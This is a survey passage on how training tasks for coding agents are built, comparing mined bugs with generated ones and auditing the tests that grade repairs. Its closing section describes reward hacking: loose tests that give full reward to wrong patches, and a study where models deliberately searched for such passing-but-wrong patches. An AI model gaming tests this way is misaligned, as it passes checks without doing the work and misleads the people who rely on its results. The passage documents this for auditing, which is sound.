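Generated bugs also affect parts of a project that mined bugs rarely do. SWE-bench has 11 tasks from the web framework Flask, which break 15 of the 207 tests involved. Yang and colleagues used LM Modify to make 267 bugs in Flask, which break 422 of 474 tests. Project history contains few bugs that existing tests would catch, because most tests in a well-run project are added together with working code and maintainers seldom merge a change that makes them fail.

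### Generation still needs environments that run

*SWE-Synth* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2025) generates tasks entirely by rewriting code. A program removes the body of a function, or of every method in a class, and the open model Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B rewrites it from the header and documentation. In one example, the program removed the methods of a class that encodes data as text in pydantic, a Python library for checking data. One rewritten version left out the error handling around a decoding call. Another called `b64encode` instead of `encodebytes`, and the slight difference in output made a test fail. People who don't know a library well make the same kinds of mistake.

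They also tried to choose better places for the bugs, because a function picked at random may hardly matter to the program. They ran the tests once for each version of a project and counted how many tests execute each function or class c, a number they write as deg(c). The chance of picking c is then

P(c) = deg(c) / (sum of deg over all functions and classes).

Picking functions in proportion to the number of tests that execute them made the bugs only slightly harder. A repair agent failed on 89.4% of them, compared with 87.0% of the bugs in functions picked uniformly at random. Bugs made by rewriting a whole class were harder still, and the agent failed on 94.1% of them.

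Pham and colleagues made 21,804 damaged versions of seven projects and kept the 9,459 that compiled and failed at least one test. The agent gets the log of the failing tests in place of issue text. The log shows where the program failed, which users' reports often don't. Even so, their agent, running on the same Qwen model, repaired only 1,661 of the 9,459 with three attempts at each.

In a test of whether the synthetic bugs look real, 11 people with Python experience labeled bugs as real or synthetic. They saw the damaged code, its fix, an error log and a short description written by a model. They were right in 55% of their 377 answers, barely better than guessing, and answered "real" for 65% of the real bugs and 55% of the synthetic ones. They judged short pieces of code outside their projects, so the study shows that individual bugs look plausible but gives little evidence about whether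 the whole set resembles the bugs that developers report.

The seven projects came from SWE-Gym, for which Pan and colleagues had already done the slow work of building environments. For *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) had to do more of this work themselves. They began with more than 1,000 GitHub repositories and kept those that could be built in a container and had tests that ran. Even with an agent repairing environments and installing missing dependencies, only 77 remained.

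From these, they generated about 140,000 candidate bugs and kept 60,000. They discarded candidates whose failures they could not reproduce, whose issue text did not match the failure or gave away the repair, or that were too easy. They had also improved the yield beforehand by choosing where to put the bugs. They ran each project's tests and recorded which functions each test involved. If Γ(t) is the set of functions linked to test t, a bug may go only into

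F = the union of Γ(t) over the selected tests t.

The model that writes the bug also receives the relevant tests, which show the behaviour it has to break. In a comparison on 25 repositories, 50.7% of candidate bugs were usable when the model had the tests (24,995 of 49,318), compared with 35.0% when it didn't (20,638 of 59,002).

Han and colleagues kept an average of about 780 tasks per repository and could presumably make more. But each new repository needs its own environment, and more than nine in ten of the repositories they tried did not provide one. Mining covers far more repositories, with 12,800 in OpenSWE alone. This matters because Yang and colleagues found that models learn more from the same number of trajectories when these come from more repositories. One way around the limit on repositories is to have a model write the project as well as the tasks, as in *Training Versatile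 Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*.

Other projects change how the bugs arise. BugPilot, for example, uses accidental bugs. *SWE-at-Scale* describes training a model to write bugs by learning from real fixes in reverse, since models that only follow a prompt tend to repeat familiar bugs. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) criticizes most existing pipelines for ignoring the experience of the agent being trained.

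### Real changes with generated parts

Another approach is to start with real material and generate only the missing parts. For R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues took commits from Python projects with long histories. They kept small changes, with at most five non-test files and 100 edited lines, and had a language model pick out the interesting ones. They then looked for versions of the old dependencies that would work together. A typical script for pandas tries Python 3.7 with matching libraries, then Python 3.8, then 3.10, and stops at the first combination that builds. They call this process semi-manual and hard to scale.

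When a commit had no tests, a model was given the gold patch and wrote them. Another model wrote the issue text from the commit message, the code change, and the test results before and after the change. Early attempts that used only the code change produced vague descriptions, and adding the failing tests made them more precise.

The prompt told the model to describe the bug without revealing the solution, but this is hard for a writer who has seen the fix. One generated issue for the image library Pillow is titled "Calling `load()` Before `draft()` Causes `draft()` to Fail for JPEG Images". A user would probably have noticed only that thumbnails took too much time or memory. The title gives the cause, the order of two calls inside the library, which leaves much less for the agent to find.

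Jain and colleagues collected 8,135 tasks for R2E-Gym, over 2.5 times as many as they could have made from GitHub issues. After removing the repositories that SWE-bench uses, they had 4,578 tasks from 10 repositories. The environments for these tasks take up 4 TB, because each old commit needs its own. R2E-Gym therefore doesn't need written issues, but it still takes most of the resources that mining does.

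*SWE-Mirror* (Wang, Zan and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the human-written issue and avoids building its environment by moving the problem into another project that already has one. Suppose an invoicing library once had a bug report that splitting an invoice into instalments lost a cent. The restaurant library does something similar and its environment works, so a model can plant the same kind of bug there.

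To find suitable issues, a model reads a project's README and suggests five keywords, and a search with these returns up to 20 popular projects of a similar kind. Rules and a language model then screen the issues and pull requests of those projects. On a test set of 100 issues that the researchers had sorted by hand, the model accepted 43 of the 50 good ones and 8 of the 50 bad ones. The transfer takes several steps:

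1. A model summarizes the issue without naming the original code: what the feature does, what went wrong, and what should have happened.
2. An agent adds a test for the correct behaviour to the new project. The test must pass, because the new project doesn't have the bug yet.
3. Another agent edits the project's code until the test fails. The reverse of this edit becomes the gold patch.
4. A model writes issue text for the new project, using the original issue, the new test and the gold patch.
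5. A program runs all the tests on the damaged code, then with the new test added, and then with the gold patch applied, and discards any task with unstable or unexpected results.

Unlike SWE-smith, this process produces hidden tests, like those in a mined task. Wang and colleagues started with 400 hand-picked issues, 100 for each of four languages, and 46% became valid tasks. The share was 68% for Python, 52% for JavaScript, 36% for Go and 28% for Rust. In Go and Rust, the model's edits often stopped the project from compiling, which is rarely a problem in the other two languages.

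Three people then compared the 184 successful tasks with the original issues. They judged 115 highly consistent, 41 moderately consistent and 21 inconsistent, and had no majority verdict on seven. So about 85% of the tasks kept the substance of the real issue, or 88% if the seven are left out. These issues were hand-picked, and issues that pass only the automatic screening may do worse.

The full dataset has 60,671 tasks from 40 repositories and takes up 100 GB. Some tasks are versions of the same human issue, because the pipeline can produce several from one issue and a program removes only those with the same fail-to-pass tests or overlapping changes. More than three quarters of the tasks are in Python, and all the JavaScript tasks come from a single repository. Wang and colleagues took the 40 environments from collections that miners had already built, choosing ones whose tests finish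 within five minutes and use no more than 1 GB of memory, which excludes large, slow projects.

*SWE-Future* (2026) describes another middle course. A model forecasts the kinds of work a project is likely to need next, and the pipeline generates tasks of those kinds from the project's current code, without copying past pull requests. The dataset so far has only 200 tasks from 61 repositories.

### Checking a solution without running tests

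All these methods use tests to confirm that a bug exists and that a repair works, so code with few tests yields few tasks. This is a problem for a company that wants to train a model on its own poorly tested code. SERA (Shen et al.) removes the need for tests.

Shen and colleagues went through 121 of the SWE-smith repositories function by function. For each function, they told the teacher, the open model GLM-4.5-Air, that there was a related bug of a type drawn at random from 51, although they had not planted one. The teacher looked for something to change and often reorganized code or improved documentation instead of fixing a bug. Shen and colleagues welcome this, because many real pull requests do the same. The teacher then described its change as a pull request, following an example from SWE-bench Verified, and made a new attempt from that description alone.

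If P₁ is the set of changed lines in the original patch and P₂ the set in the new attempt, the score is

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|.

If the original patch has ten lines and the new attempt contains six of them, r is 0.6. Shen and colleagues call an attempt "hard-verified" if r is 1 and "soft-verified" if r is between 0 and 1. Because r compares text, a correct solution that is written differently can score close to zero.

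They defend the score with an analysis of 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, in which systems whose patches overlapped more with the reference patches on average also solved more tasks. This shows that overlap can rank whole systems, which is easier than judging whether a single patch is correct. They base their finding that stricter checking hardly matters on models trained with different minimum values of r, including zero, whose scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.066). With three training runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Shen and colleagues suspect that a model early in training mainly needs practice in navigating and editing code, and that correctness may matter more later.

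Shen and colleagues' best model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 25,000 trajectories from a stronger teacher, GLM-4.6. It solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token context and 54.2% with a 64,000-token context. The $2,000 they report as the cost of their method is the cost of matching the best earlier model with fully open code and data, which scored 42.2%. At their price of 17 cents per GLM-4.6 trajectory, including training, the 25,000 trajectories for their best model cost about $4,300.

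They also report that SERA is 57 times cheaper than SWE-smith, based on a cost of $3,395 for SWE-smith and a predicted $60 for SERA to reach 32.6% on the benchmark. But SERA started from a stronger base model. Qwen 3-32B already solved 24.4% of the tasks before training, while the older Qwen model that Yang and colleagues trained on SWE-smith solved about 7%. SWE-smith also used a more expensive teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fairer test used the same base model, the same teacher and 4,776 trajectories from each source. SERA's advantage there was clear but much smaller than a factor of 57 suggests, with a score of 30.0% against 25.3% for SWE-smith.

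Making the bug is a small part of the cost. Shen and colleagues put the cost of a SWE-smith trajectory at 52 cents: 41 for the teacher's attempt, 5 for the issue text and 6 for training. Only 36% of the teacher's attempts at SWE-smith tasks succeeded, so a successful trajectory costs over a dollar if the failures are counted. SERA saves money by using a cheap open teacher and keeping attempts that a test-based filter would reject.

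Because SERA doesn't need tests, it can also produce large amounts of data from a single project. Shen and colleagues trained a model on 8,000 trajectories from Django for about $1,300. It solved 52.2% of the Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while its teacher solved 51.2%. They point out that Django is public and that the base model had probably seen it in training, so a private project might benefit less.

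### Cost, storage and labour compared with mining

The table compares three mined datasets with two generated ones. A dash means that the developers gave no comparable figure.

| Dataset | Made by | Kind | Tasks | Repositories | Spending | Storage | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Pan and colleagues | Mined | 2,438 | 11 | – | 6 TB | 200 hours |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Badertdinov and colleagues | Mined | 32,079 | 3,617 | $1,900 (setup only) | 26 TiB | – |
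| OpenSWE | Fu and colleagues | Mined | 45,320 | 12,800 | $891,000 | – | – |
| SWE-smith | Yang and colleagues | Generated | 50,137 | 128 | $1,360 | 295 GB | 20 hours |
| SWE-Mirror | Wang and colleagues | Generated | 60,671 | 40 | – | 100 GB | – |

The storage saving comes entirely from reusing containers. SWE-smith and SWE-Mirror both need about 2.5 GB per repository, about as much as SWE-Gym needs for a single task. Mined tasks can also share containers, as Liang and colleagues showed, but only if they come from changes made at about the same time.

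Yang and colleagues measured the saving in labour on Flask. Collecting its 11 SWE-bench tasks had taken an estimated 38 hours of human work. For SWE-smith, setting up the project took 10 minutes, and generating and testing 267 bugs took another 37 minutes of machine time and $2.47, not counting the issue text. The 38 hours date from when people wrote the installation instructions for each old version by hand. Badertdinov and colleagues now leave this to an agent, so the gap in human labour has narrowed.

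The difference in cost also depends on whether it is measured per task or per repository. OpenSWE cost about $20 per task, roughly 700 times as much as SWE-smith, which cost less than 3 cents. Per repository, OpenSWE cost about $70 and SWE-smith about $11, which is less than seven times as much. Much of SWE-smith's low cost per task comes from generating almost 400 tasks from each repository, compared with three or four for OpenSWE.

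## How do generated bugs differ from real ones?

Injected bugs are usually smaller than mined ones, and most are in a single place. Tao and colleagues measured these differences in SWE-Lego, their dataset of 18,409 mined tasks and 13,710 injected ones. They selected the mined tasks using the rules of the first SWE-rebench and created the injected ones with two of SWE-smith's strategies, LM Rewrite and procedural modification.

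| Average per task | Mined | Injected |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the issue text | 135 | 168 |
| Files changed | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Separate places changed | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| Lines changed | 138.0 | 18.8 |
| Fail-to-pass tests | 12.4 | 10.9 |
| Pass-to-pass tests | 74.6 | 41.2 |

These averages make most real fixes look larger than they are, because a few enormous pull requests raise the mean. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,068 real bugs from 100 repositories in 22 languages. The mean fix changes 16.3 lines, but the median fix changes seven lines in one file, and the largest changes 3,905. *SWE-at-Scale* reports a mean of 14.3 lines for SWE-bench Verified. The 18.8 lines for injected bugs also overstate the size of the fault. When a model rewrites a whole function, most of the new lines do the same job as the old ones, and the mistake may be on just one of them. The 1.0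 files and 1.3 places are more informative, because they show that injected bugs, unlike some real bugs, hardly ever need coordinated edits in several parts of a project.

Tao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 sort the tasks into ten types of bug.

| Type of bug | Mined | Injected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic or condition | 29.9% | 49.4% |
| Interface that no longer matches what callers expect | 26.6% | 12.8% |
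| Mishandled input or edge case | 16.1% | 5.9% |
| Missing import, name or attribute | 8.3% | 19.3% |
| Departure from an outside standard or protocol | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Stale or wrongly shared state | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Broken class constructor or inheritance | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Three other types | 3.0% | 1.1% |

Many of the mined bugs involve how a program deals with its callers, unusual inputs or a published standard, while the injected bugs are mostly internal to the program. Missing names are common among the injected bugs because, when a script deletes an assignment or a base class, other code still refers to what was removed. A developer would usually notice such a mistake the first time the code ran.

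Scattered changes also make tasks harder. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) studied 45,769 tasks from SWE-smith and SWE-rebench that the model Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted about five times each. The model solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt and 32.5% on none. The researchers trained a predictor on 54 features that can be computed without running an agent, such as the shape of the gold patch, the size of the repository and the grammar of the issue text. Given one solved and one unsolved task, the predictor ranks them correctly about 86% of the time. It relies mostly on the number of separate pieces in the patch and the size of the repository. The wording of the issue matters mainly for tasks of medium difficulty. About four fifths of the tasks came from SWE-smith, so the predictor may partly have learned to tell injected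 tasks from mined ones.

### Why injection makes local faults

SWE-smith's programs and prompts mostly work on one function at a time, and the test filter accepts any change that makes a passing test fail, so the process does not favour bugs that involve several modules. *SWE-Hub* (2026), which describes a production system for training tasks, notes that flipping a single comparison satisfies the filter but teaches the model little. The failing test tends to be close to the edit, and the generated issue text often reveals the cause. Prompts can narrow the range of bugs further. One in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* asks for bugs "commonly found in real software development" and gives off-by-one errors and null pointer exceptions as examples, so a model following it will tend to produce textbook mistakes.

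In the restaurant library, changing `share + 1` to `share - 1` breaks the test of `split_bill` itself, and an agent that reads the function will see why. Suppose instead that a developer tidies up `split_bill` so that the last guests pay the leftover cents. Every test of the function still passes. But the code that prints receipts, in a file the developer never touched, assumes that the first guest pays the most, so it now prints the wrong names.

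Local edits also explain why hundreds of injected bugs can share one environment, since they leave the project's dependencies alone.

An injected bug must also break a test that the project already has, whereas a mined bug usually got past the project's tests until the developer who fixed it added one that catches it. Real bugs can therefore survive for a long time. In the snapshots chosen by Lieret and colleagues, the lines that developers would later repair had stood unchanged for a median of 481 days, and the repair was another 293 days away. The subtlest bugs may be the ones that existing tests are least able to confirm, so requiring a bug to break one discards them. *SWE-Hub* calls this the "Verification Coverage Paradox" and suggests having a model write a new test whenever a plausible bug breaks no existing test. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*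 (2025) describes a different remedy, a second change that weakens the existing tests so that they no longer reveal the bug to the agent that has to repair it.

Deliberate injection can aim for faults with wider effects. *SWE-Hub* uses an agent to find code that the tests exercise and other parts of the project depend on. The agent picks a motive at random, such as a speed improvement or a simplification, and rewrites a block of code to fit that motive while quietly breaking something the callers rely on. Another agent writes the issue text in one of several voices, from a terse user to a methodical maintainer. A filter rejects any text that names the changed function as the cause or proposes a fix.

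### Bugs made by accident

Developers usually break code by accident while working on something else. Sonwane and colleagues built BugPilot on this observation. They gave a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4 one of SWE-smith's 128 repositories and told it to devise and add a new feature. The feature had to involve related changes in at least two files and leave existing behaviour intact. They then ran the project's tests. If any now failed, the repository became a task, and a model wrote the issue text from the output of the failed tests. In the restaurant library, an agent might add a tip option and set it to 10% by default, which would change three shares of 300 cents to three of 330.

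The researchers call this method FeatAdd. Some of its bugs may not be accidents because, according to the paper's outline of the pipeline, if no test fails, the researchers ask the model to keep changing the code until one does.

For comparison, they also told the same agent to plant a subtle bug that a developer could find only with a debugger, a method they call BugInstruct. Most of the planted bugs involved stale state or objects that two parts of a program wrongly share, both of which the prompt had suggested. SWE-smith's bugs more often involve faulty logic. The FeatAdd bugs are spread most evenly over the ten types, and their distribution resembles those of SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, in which people wrote the code changes.

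The patches that introduce accidental bugs are larger than real patches. The average FeatAdd patch touches 4.2 files and adds 416 lines net, whereas the average patch in SWE-bench Verified touches 1.2 files and adds six. About half of the FeatAdd lines are documentation, and about half of the files are new. These numbers measure the whole feature, but an agent solving the task only has to fix the mistake inside it, which may be tiny.

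The next table shows how often three models solved each kind of task, all in the same harness.

| Source of the tasks | Files changed | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.2 | 66.9% | 29.3% | 65.7% |
| R2E-Gym | 2.6 | 63.5% | 32.8% | 68.7% |
| SWE-smith | 1.2 | 65.9% | 29.4% | 77.5% |
| BugInstruct | 1.3 | 54.6% | 13.4% | 67.8% |
| FeatAdd | 4.2 | 41.4% | 18.5% | 53.4% |

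The accidental bugs were the hardest for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, but GPT-4o did worse on the planted bugs, although Sonwane and colleagues describe the accidental bugs as the hardest for all three models.

Some FeatAdd tasks are hard because the issue text doesn't clearly identify a fault in the code. In Faker, a library that invents names and addresses for testing, the agent added a module of technology terms. This broke an existing test that compares the list of modules with a fixed list. The new module is reported in the issue text as an unexpected extra, though it is the feature the agent meant to add. In a task from Pygments, which colours source code for display, the test fails because a colour scheme has become easier to read than a stored value, and the error message includes congratulations on the improvement. The issue text is about the test and doesn't specify how the code should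 behave. In a third task, from a library that splits web addresses into parts, three examples in the documentation fail but the software seems to work, according to the issue text. Sonwane and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the types of bug, so they don't show how common such tasks are.

The training results favour accidental bugs only slightly. Sonwane and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,621 successful trajectories from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, which brought it to 49.9% on SWE-bench Verified. They then continued training on about 1,200 more trajectories from a single source, and compared the sources:

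- FeatAdd: 51.9%
- R2E-Gym: 50.7%
- SWE-smith: 50.5%
- BugInstruct: 49.9%

Each score is an average over three runs. The lead over R2E-Gym is 1.2 points, or six tasks out of 500. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the same extra training on FeatAdd lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%. Reinforcement learning on FeatAdd bugs did somewhat better, reaching 52.4% with the larger model and 42.2% with the smaller, but it was not tried on any other kind of bug. The best model scored 54.6% and was trained on every source except BugInstruct.

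Accidental bugs also take far more tokens to generate. *SWE-at-Scale* reports that FeatAdd uses 2.29 million tokens per finished task, compared with 4,500 to 10,200 for asking a model to plant a bug in chosen code. Sonwane and colleagues also expect accidental bugs to become rarer, since a better agent will break less when it adds a feature. They suggest letting the weaker student model make the bugs.

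### Bugs learned from real fixes

Researchers can also use real bug fixes to train models to generate bugs, because a fix applied in reverse turns correct code into faulty code. This idea predates coding agents. *Learning How to Mutate Source Code from Bug-Fixes* (2018) describes extracting the code before and after 787,178 bug-fixing commits in Java projects and training a neural network to turn fixed methods back into buggy ones.

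*SWE-at-Scale* applies this to whole files in Python repositories. It starts with more than 134,000 pairs of issues and fixes from four public collections, including SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, and removes every project that appears in SWE-bench Verified. It also discards patches that only change comments, imports or formatting, and checks that each remaining patch works in both directions, which leaves 13,407 fixes from 688 repositories. The paper then trains Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, to read a correct file and output the patch that would bring the bug back. The model isn't told where to put the bug, so it has to learn where bugs are likely and what goes wrong there.

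In a variant called SWE-at-Scale+, the trained model instead describes the change in plain language, and another model carries it out. The second model receives the description as an ordinary request, so that it does not fall back on its usual ways of making bugs. Both versions then follow SWE-smith's procedure for testing the bug and writing the issue text.

The researchers had each method try to plant a bug in the files behind the SWE-bench Verified tasks, with up to five attempts per file. They counted a bug as usable if it broke a test and a person judged it more than trivial. SWE-at-Scale+ produced a usable bug for 94.0% of the targets, compared with 72.6% for the direct version and 72.2% for the best run of SWE-smith's LM Rewrite. FeatAdd did far worse because agents often add a feature without breaking anything.

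They also measured how varied the bugs in a single file are. If p(k) is the share of a file's usable bugs that belong to type k, the variety is the entropy

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k).

H measures how varied the bug types are. It is 0 if all the bugs are of one type and 2 if they divide evenly among four types. After 200 attempts at each of 50 files, H averaged 2.06 for SWE-at-Scale and 1.22 for LM Modify. Of the usable bugs, 88% from SWE-at-Scale and 62% from LM Modify were distinct. LM Modify, which only prompts a general model, apparently starts repeating bugs sooner.

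A reversed fix differs from the change that introduced the bug. The original mistake may have been made years earlier in a large, mostly sensible change, while the fix touches only a few lines. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) describes tasks built from the introducing commit instead. An agent may have to spot the problem while reviewing that commit, repair it from a description of the symptoms, or write a test that exposes it.

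### What preference, variety and difficulty can show

*SWE-at-Scale* also asked three software engineers, each with at least three years' experience, to compare a generated issue and patch with the real SWE-bench Verified task for the same code and choose the one they would be more likely to meet in real software development. By majority vote, they chose the generated bug in 55.9% of cases for SWE-at-Scale and 61.2% for SWE-at-Scale+. The best result for LM Rewrite was 51.8%, and LM Modify did much worse.

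A perfect imitation would score 50% on this test, because the judges could only guess. A score of 61% means that the engineers' picture of a typical bug differs from what is in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark draws on 12 well-established libraries, and many of its issues concern specialized behaviour that most engineers never meet. The issue texts may also have influenced the votes, since the prompt for the generated ones asks for a tidy GitHub-style report of what happened and what should have happened. On this measure, LM Rewrite already passes as real, but the engineers could evidently tell LM Modify's bugs from real ones.

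Counts of bug types are also weak evidence. A model assigns the types, and a category such as "wrong logic" covers both a flipped comparison and a mistake that takes days to understand. An even spread of types is not necessarily realistic, since real bugs cluster. Logic and interface errors make up more than half of the mined tasks in SWE-Lego. *SWE-at-Scale* balanced the types in its training data as far as the supply of real fixes allowed, so some of the evenness in the output comes from that choice.

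Solve rates are the most common evidence of quality. The table shows the share of tasks that four agents solved, rounded to whole percentages. DeepSWE is a set of 113 long tasks that experts wrote from scratch. DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated the bugs in the LM Modify and LM Rewrite rows.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 92% | 70% | 94% | 97% |
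| DeepSWE | 54% | 24% | 63% | 59% |
| LM Modify | 80% | 36% | 58% | 64% |
| LM Rewrite | 68% | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| FeatAdd | 59% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| SWE-at-Scale | 48% | 32% | 42% | 44% |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33% | 17% | 35% | 37% |

The FeatAdd row probably covers very few tasks, since its unrounded figures are all exact multiples of 1/29. All four agents did worse on SWE-at-Scale+ than on DeepSWE, although the researchers conclude that their tasks approach the difficulty of expert-made ones. The lower scores are odd for bugs that change about 19 lines on average, and they suggest that something besides the complexity of the bugs makes them hard.

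The issue text is a likely explanation, because a vague description can make an easy bug look hard. In the *SWE-sweep* benchmark, an agent gets a repository with many real bugs and no description of any of them. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of the bugs. Lieret and colleagues then repeated the test on 20 of the repositories with more information, keeping the code and the bugs the same. Sol fixed 11.0% when given the names of the files to change, 19.2% when also given the line numbers, and 75.3% when given the text of the original GitHub issues instead. The FeatAdd examples show that generated descriptions are sometimes very vague.

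The comparison with SWE-bench Verified is also uneven because OpenAI's reviewers removed tasks with unclear issue texts from that benchmark, and nobody did the same for the generated sets. The benchmark's solutions may also have been in the models' training data. This could help explain why GLM-5.3-Flash solves 94% of the real tasks but only 58% of the LM Modify tasks, whose bugs are simple. In Sonwane and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 solved SWE-smith and SWE-bench Verified tasks at almost the same rate. If a similar solve rate proved realism, SWE-smith would be the most realistic generated set in that experiment and FeatAdd the least.

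The most direct test of training tasks is whether a model learns more from them, but *SWE-at-Scale* did not train a repair model on its tasks.

### What should count as real?

Researchers care about realism because skills learned on artificial bugs may not carry over to real ones. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that models trained to spot injected bugs scored above 90% on test sets made in the same way, but when they scanned real repositories, fewer than one in ten of their warnings were correct. Training first on injected bugs and then on real ones helped a great deal. This result applies less directly to repair agents, because they start with code known to be broken, whereas detectors must find rare bugs among mostly correct code, which drives up false alarms. Jiang and colleagues still consider injected bugs further from real issues than bugs derived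 from real code changes, because the mutation defines the fault and no user ever reported it.

Mined tasks are themselves a narrow selection of real work. Lieret and colleagues began with 704,386 candidate bugs and kept 0.6% of them. Besides the usual requirement of a linked issue and tests, three language models had to agree that a reader could recognize the bug from the repository alone, which removed 40% of the candidates at that stage. Training sets use similar filters and draw mostly on Python. The remaining tasks are largely bug fixes in well-tested libraries whose maintainers link their pull requests to issues. A company's internal billing system with few tests and no public issue tracker would be excluded, although an agent may well work on one.

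The requests differ too. For *RealSWE*, Kim and colleagues took the first message of real sessions with coding agents and kept the 718 that asked for a concrete piece of software work. Besides saying less than benchmark issues, the messages were less formal. Of the messages, 87% were casual in tone, while 94% of the benchmark issues were formal. To find out which differences matter, they rewrote 381 benchmark tasks in several versions that shared the same code, tests and gold patch. They then ran four models on versions with more or less information:

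- **Style.** Casual wording with all the information intact made no consistent difference.
- **Steps to reproduce a bug and details of the user's system.** Leaving these out cost little or nothing.
- **The desired behaviour.** Leaving this out of a bug report lowered the solve rate by 8.0 points on average, and by at least 7 points for every model.
- **The reason for wanting a new feature.** Leaving this out cost 3.4 points on average, though the loss was clear for only one of the four models.

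Only about 5% of real users tell an agent the desired behaviour of a fix or the reason for a feature. Generated issue texts usually state the desired behaviour, because the model that writes them has seen the failing test. GitHub issues usually state it too, so a model trained only on authentic issues could still get little practice in working out what a one-line complaint is asking for. Kim and colleagues compared seven models on the full benchmark but did not include the strongest available at the time, which may cope better with short requests.

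The kind of work differs as well. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who agreed to log their work with coding agents in public repositories, and it now holds almost 18,000 of them. The most common specific request, at 18.2% of prompts, is to explain existing code. Operations in the version-control system git account for 12.6%, and debugging and writing new code for 12.1% each. Most sessions run over several turns, and users often correct the agent. In a mined or generated task, the agent gets one complete request and cannot ask questions. The developers in the collection are early adopters who chose a particular logging tool, so other users may ask for different things.

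A real bug is also not necessarily one that a person made, since agents wrote an average of 55.3% of the lines that these developers committed. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) found that the mistakes in model-written code generally differ from human ones. It studied much older models, but if the difference persists, bugs mined from the years before coding agents will resemble those in current software less and less. The bugs in BugPilot, which an agent introduced by accident while adding a feature, may then be closer to the ones that future agents will have to repair.

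## How reliable are the issue texts and tests that grade the model?

Even a realistic task can grade a model incorrectly. If its issue text, tests and gold patch don't describe the same change, the tests may accept a wrong repair or reject a correct one.

Almost every dataset checks its tests only by confirming that at least one fails on the old code and passes with the gold patch. This covers two versions of the code, but an agent may submit any number of others. In the restaurant library, suppose an agent repairs `split_bill` by adding one cent to the first share whenever the total does not divide evenly. Three shares of 1,000 cents now sum to 1,000, and 900 cents still split into shares of 300, so both tests pass. They are too loose to catch that 1,001 cents come out as 334, 333 and 333, which is one cent short. Tests can also be too strict, for example by requiring a particular guest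 to pay the extra cent.

Developers who write tests for a pull request already have the fix and want to stop the old bug from returning. They have little reason to imagine other wrong repairs, so their tests may not catch them. The tests may also call a function that exists only in the developers' own version, so a correct fix without that function fails. Tasks made by injecting a bug rely on the project's existing tests, which developers wrote for other purposes and which may run the damaged code only incidentally.

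### An audit of three datasets

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 21,099 Python tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE in *Arctic-SWE*. They first repeated the usual check, which removed 3,238 tasks even though the makers of all three datasets had already run a similar one. In about half of the removed tasks, the gold patch did not make the task's own tests pass.

That left 17,861 tasks. For each one, an agent running on the model Qwen3.8-27B received the issue text, the gold patch, the tests and a working copy of the environment, and answered three questions in order:

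1. Does the gold patch fix the issue?
2. Do the tests grade what the issue asks for?
3. Does the issue text state everything that the tests demand?

The agent answered the second question by experiment. It wrote plausible but wrong patches from the issue text alone, such as a shortcut or a repair that covers only the reported case. It also wrote correct patches that solve the problem differently from the gold patch. The program that computes rewards in training then graded all the patches. Tests that passed a wrong patch were too loose, and tests that failed a correct one were too strict.

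The tests were too loose in 5,351 tasks, or 30% of those that had passed the usual check. In one, the image library Pillow raised an error when a user inverted a black-and-white image. The only fail-to-pass test calls the function and ignores the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned the full reward. Another issue was a request to rename a class. The agent's patch kept the old name and added the new one as an alias, and all 20 tests passed.

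An example of the opposite fault comes from a tool for Linux machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose help text left out an option. A patch that added the option to the printed text failed because the test requires the function to return the text, a requirement missing from the issue.

Sometimes the tests are fair but the issue text is incomplete. A user of cookiecutter, which creates projects from templates, reported that existing files disappear when a custom script fails. Two of the three fail-to-pass tests also require the files to survive a different kind of failure, so a patch that did what the user asked received no credit. The agent rewrote the issue text to cover both failures. It made such corrections in 1,233 tasks, and the new text had to describe what the program should do but not how to implement it. When a test depended on the internal design of the gold patch, the agent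 rejected the task, because describing that design in the issue text would have given the model an implementation to copy.

Liu and colleagues kept 7,500 tasks, of which 6,267 have their original issue text. The grades come from running code, but a model decided which patches were wrong, and no second model reviewed the rewritten issue texts. The number of loose tests found also depends on how hard someone looks for wrong patches that pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had models search for patches that pass the tests of 49 benchmark tasks but behave differently from the gold patch. Claude Sonnet 4 found them in 22% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 58%. The 30% figure may therefore be too low.

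### Where each dataset goes wrong

The table shows the outcomes for tasks that had passed the usual check. The columns don't quite add up to 100% because of rounding and a few failed audits.

| Result of the audit | R2E-Gym | SWE-rebench V2 | Scale-SWE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks audited | 3,515 | 5,308 | 9,038 | 17,861 |
| Kept, issue text unchanged | 50.0% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 35.1% |
| Kept, issue text rewritten | 9.4% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 6.9% |
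| Rejected, tests too loose | 28.1% | 21.8% | 35.5% | 30.0% |
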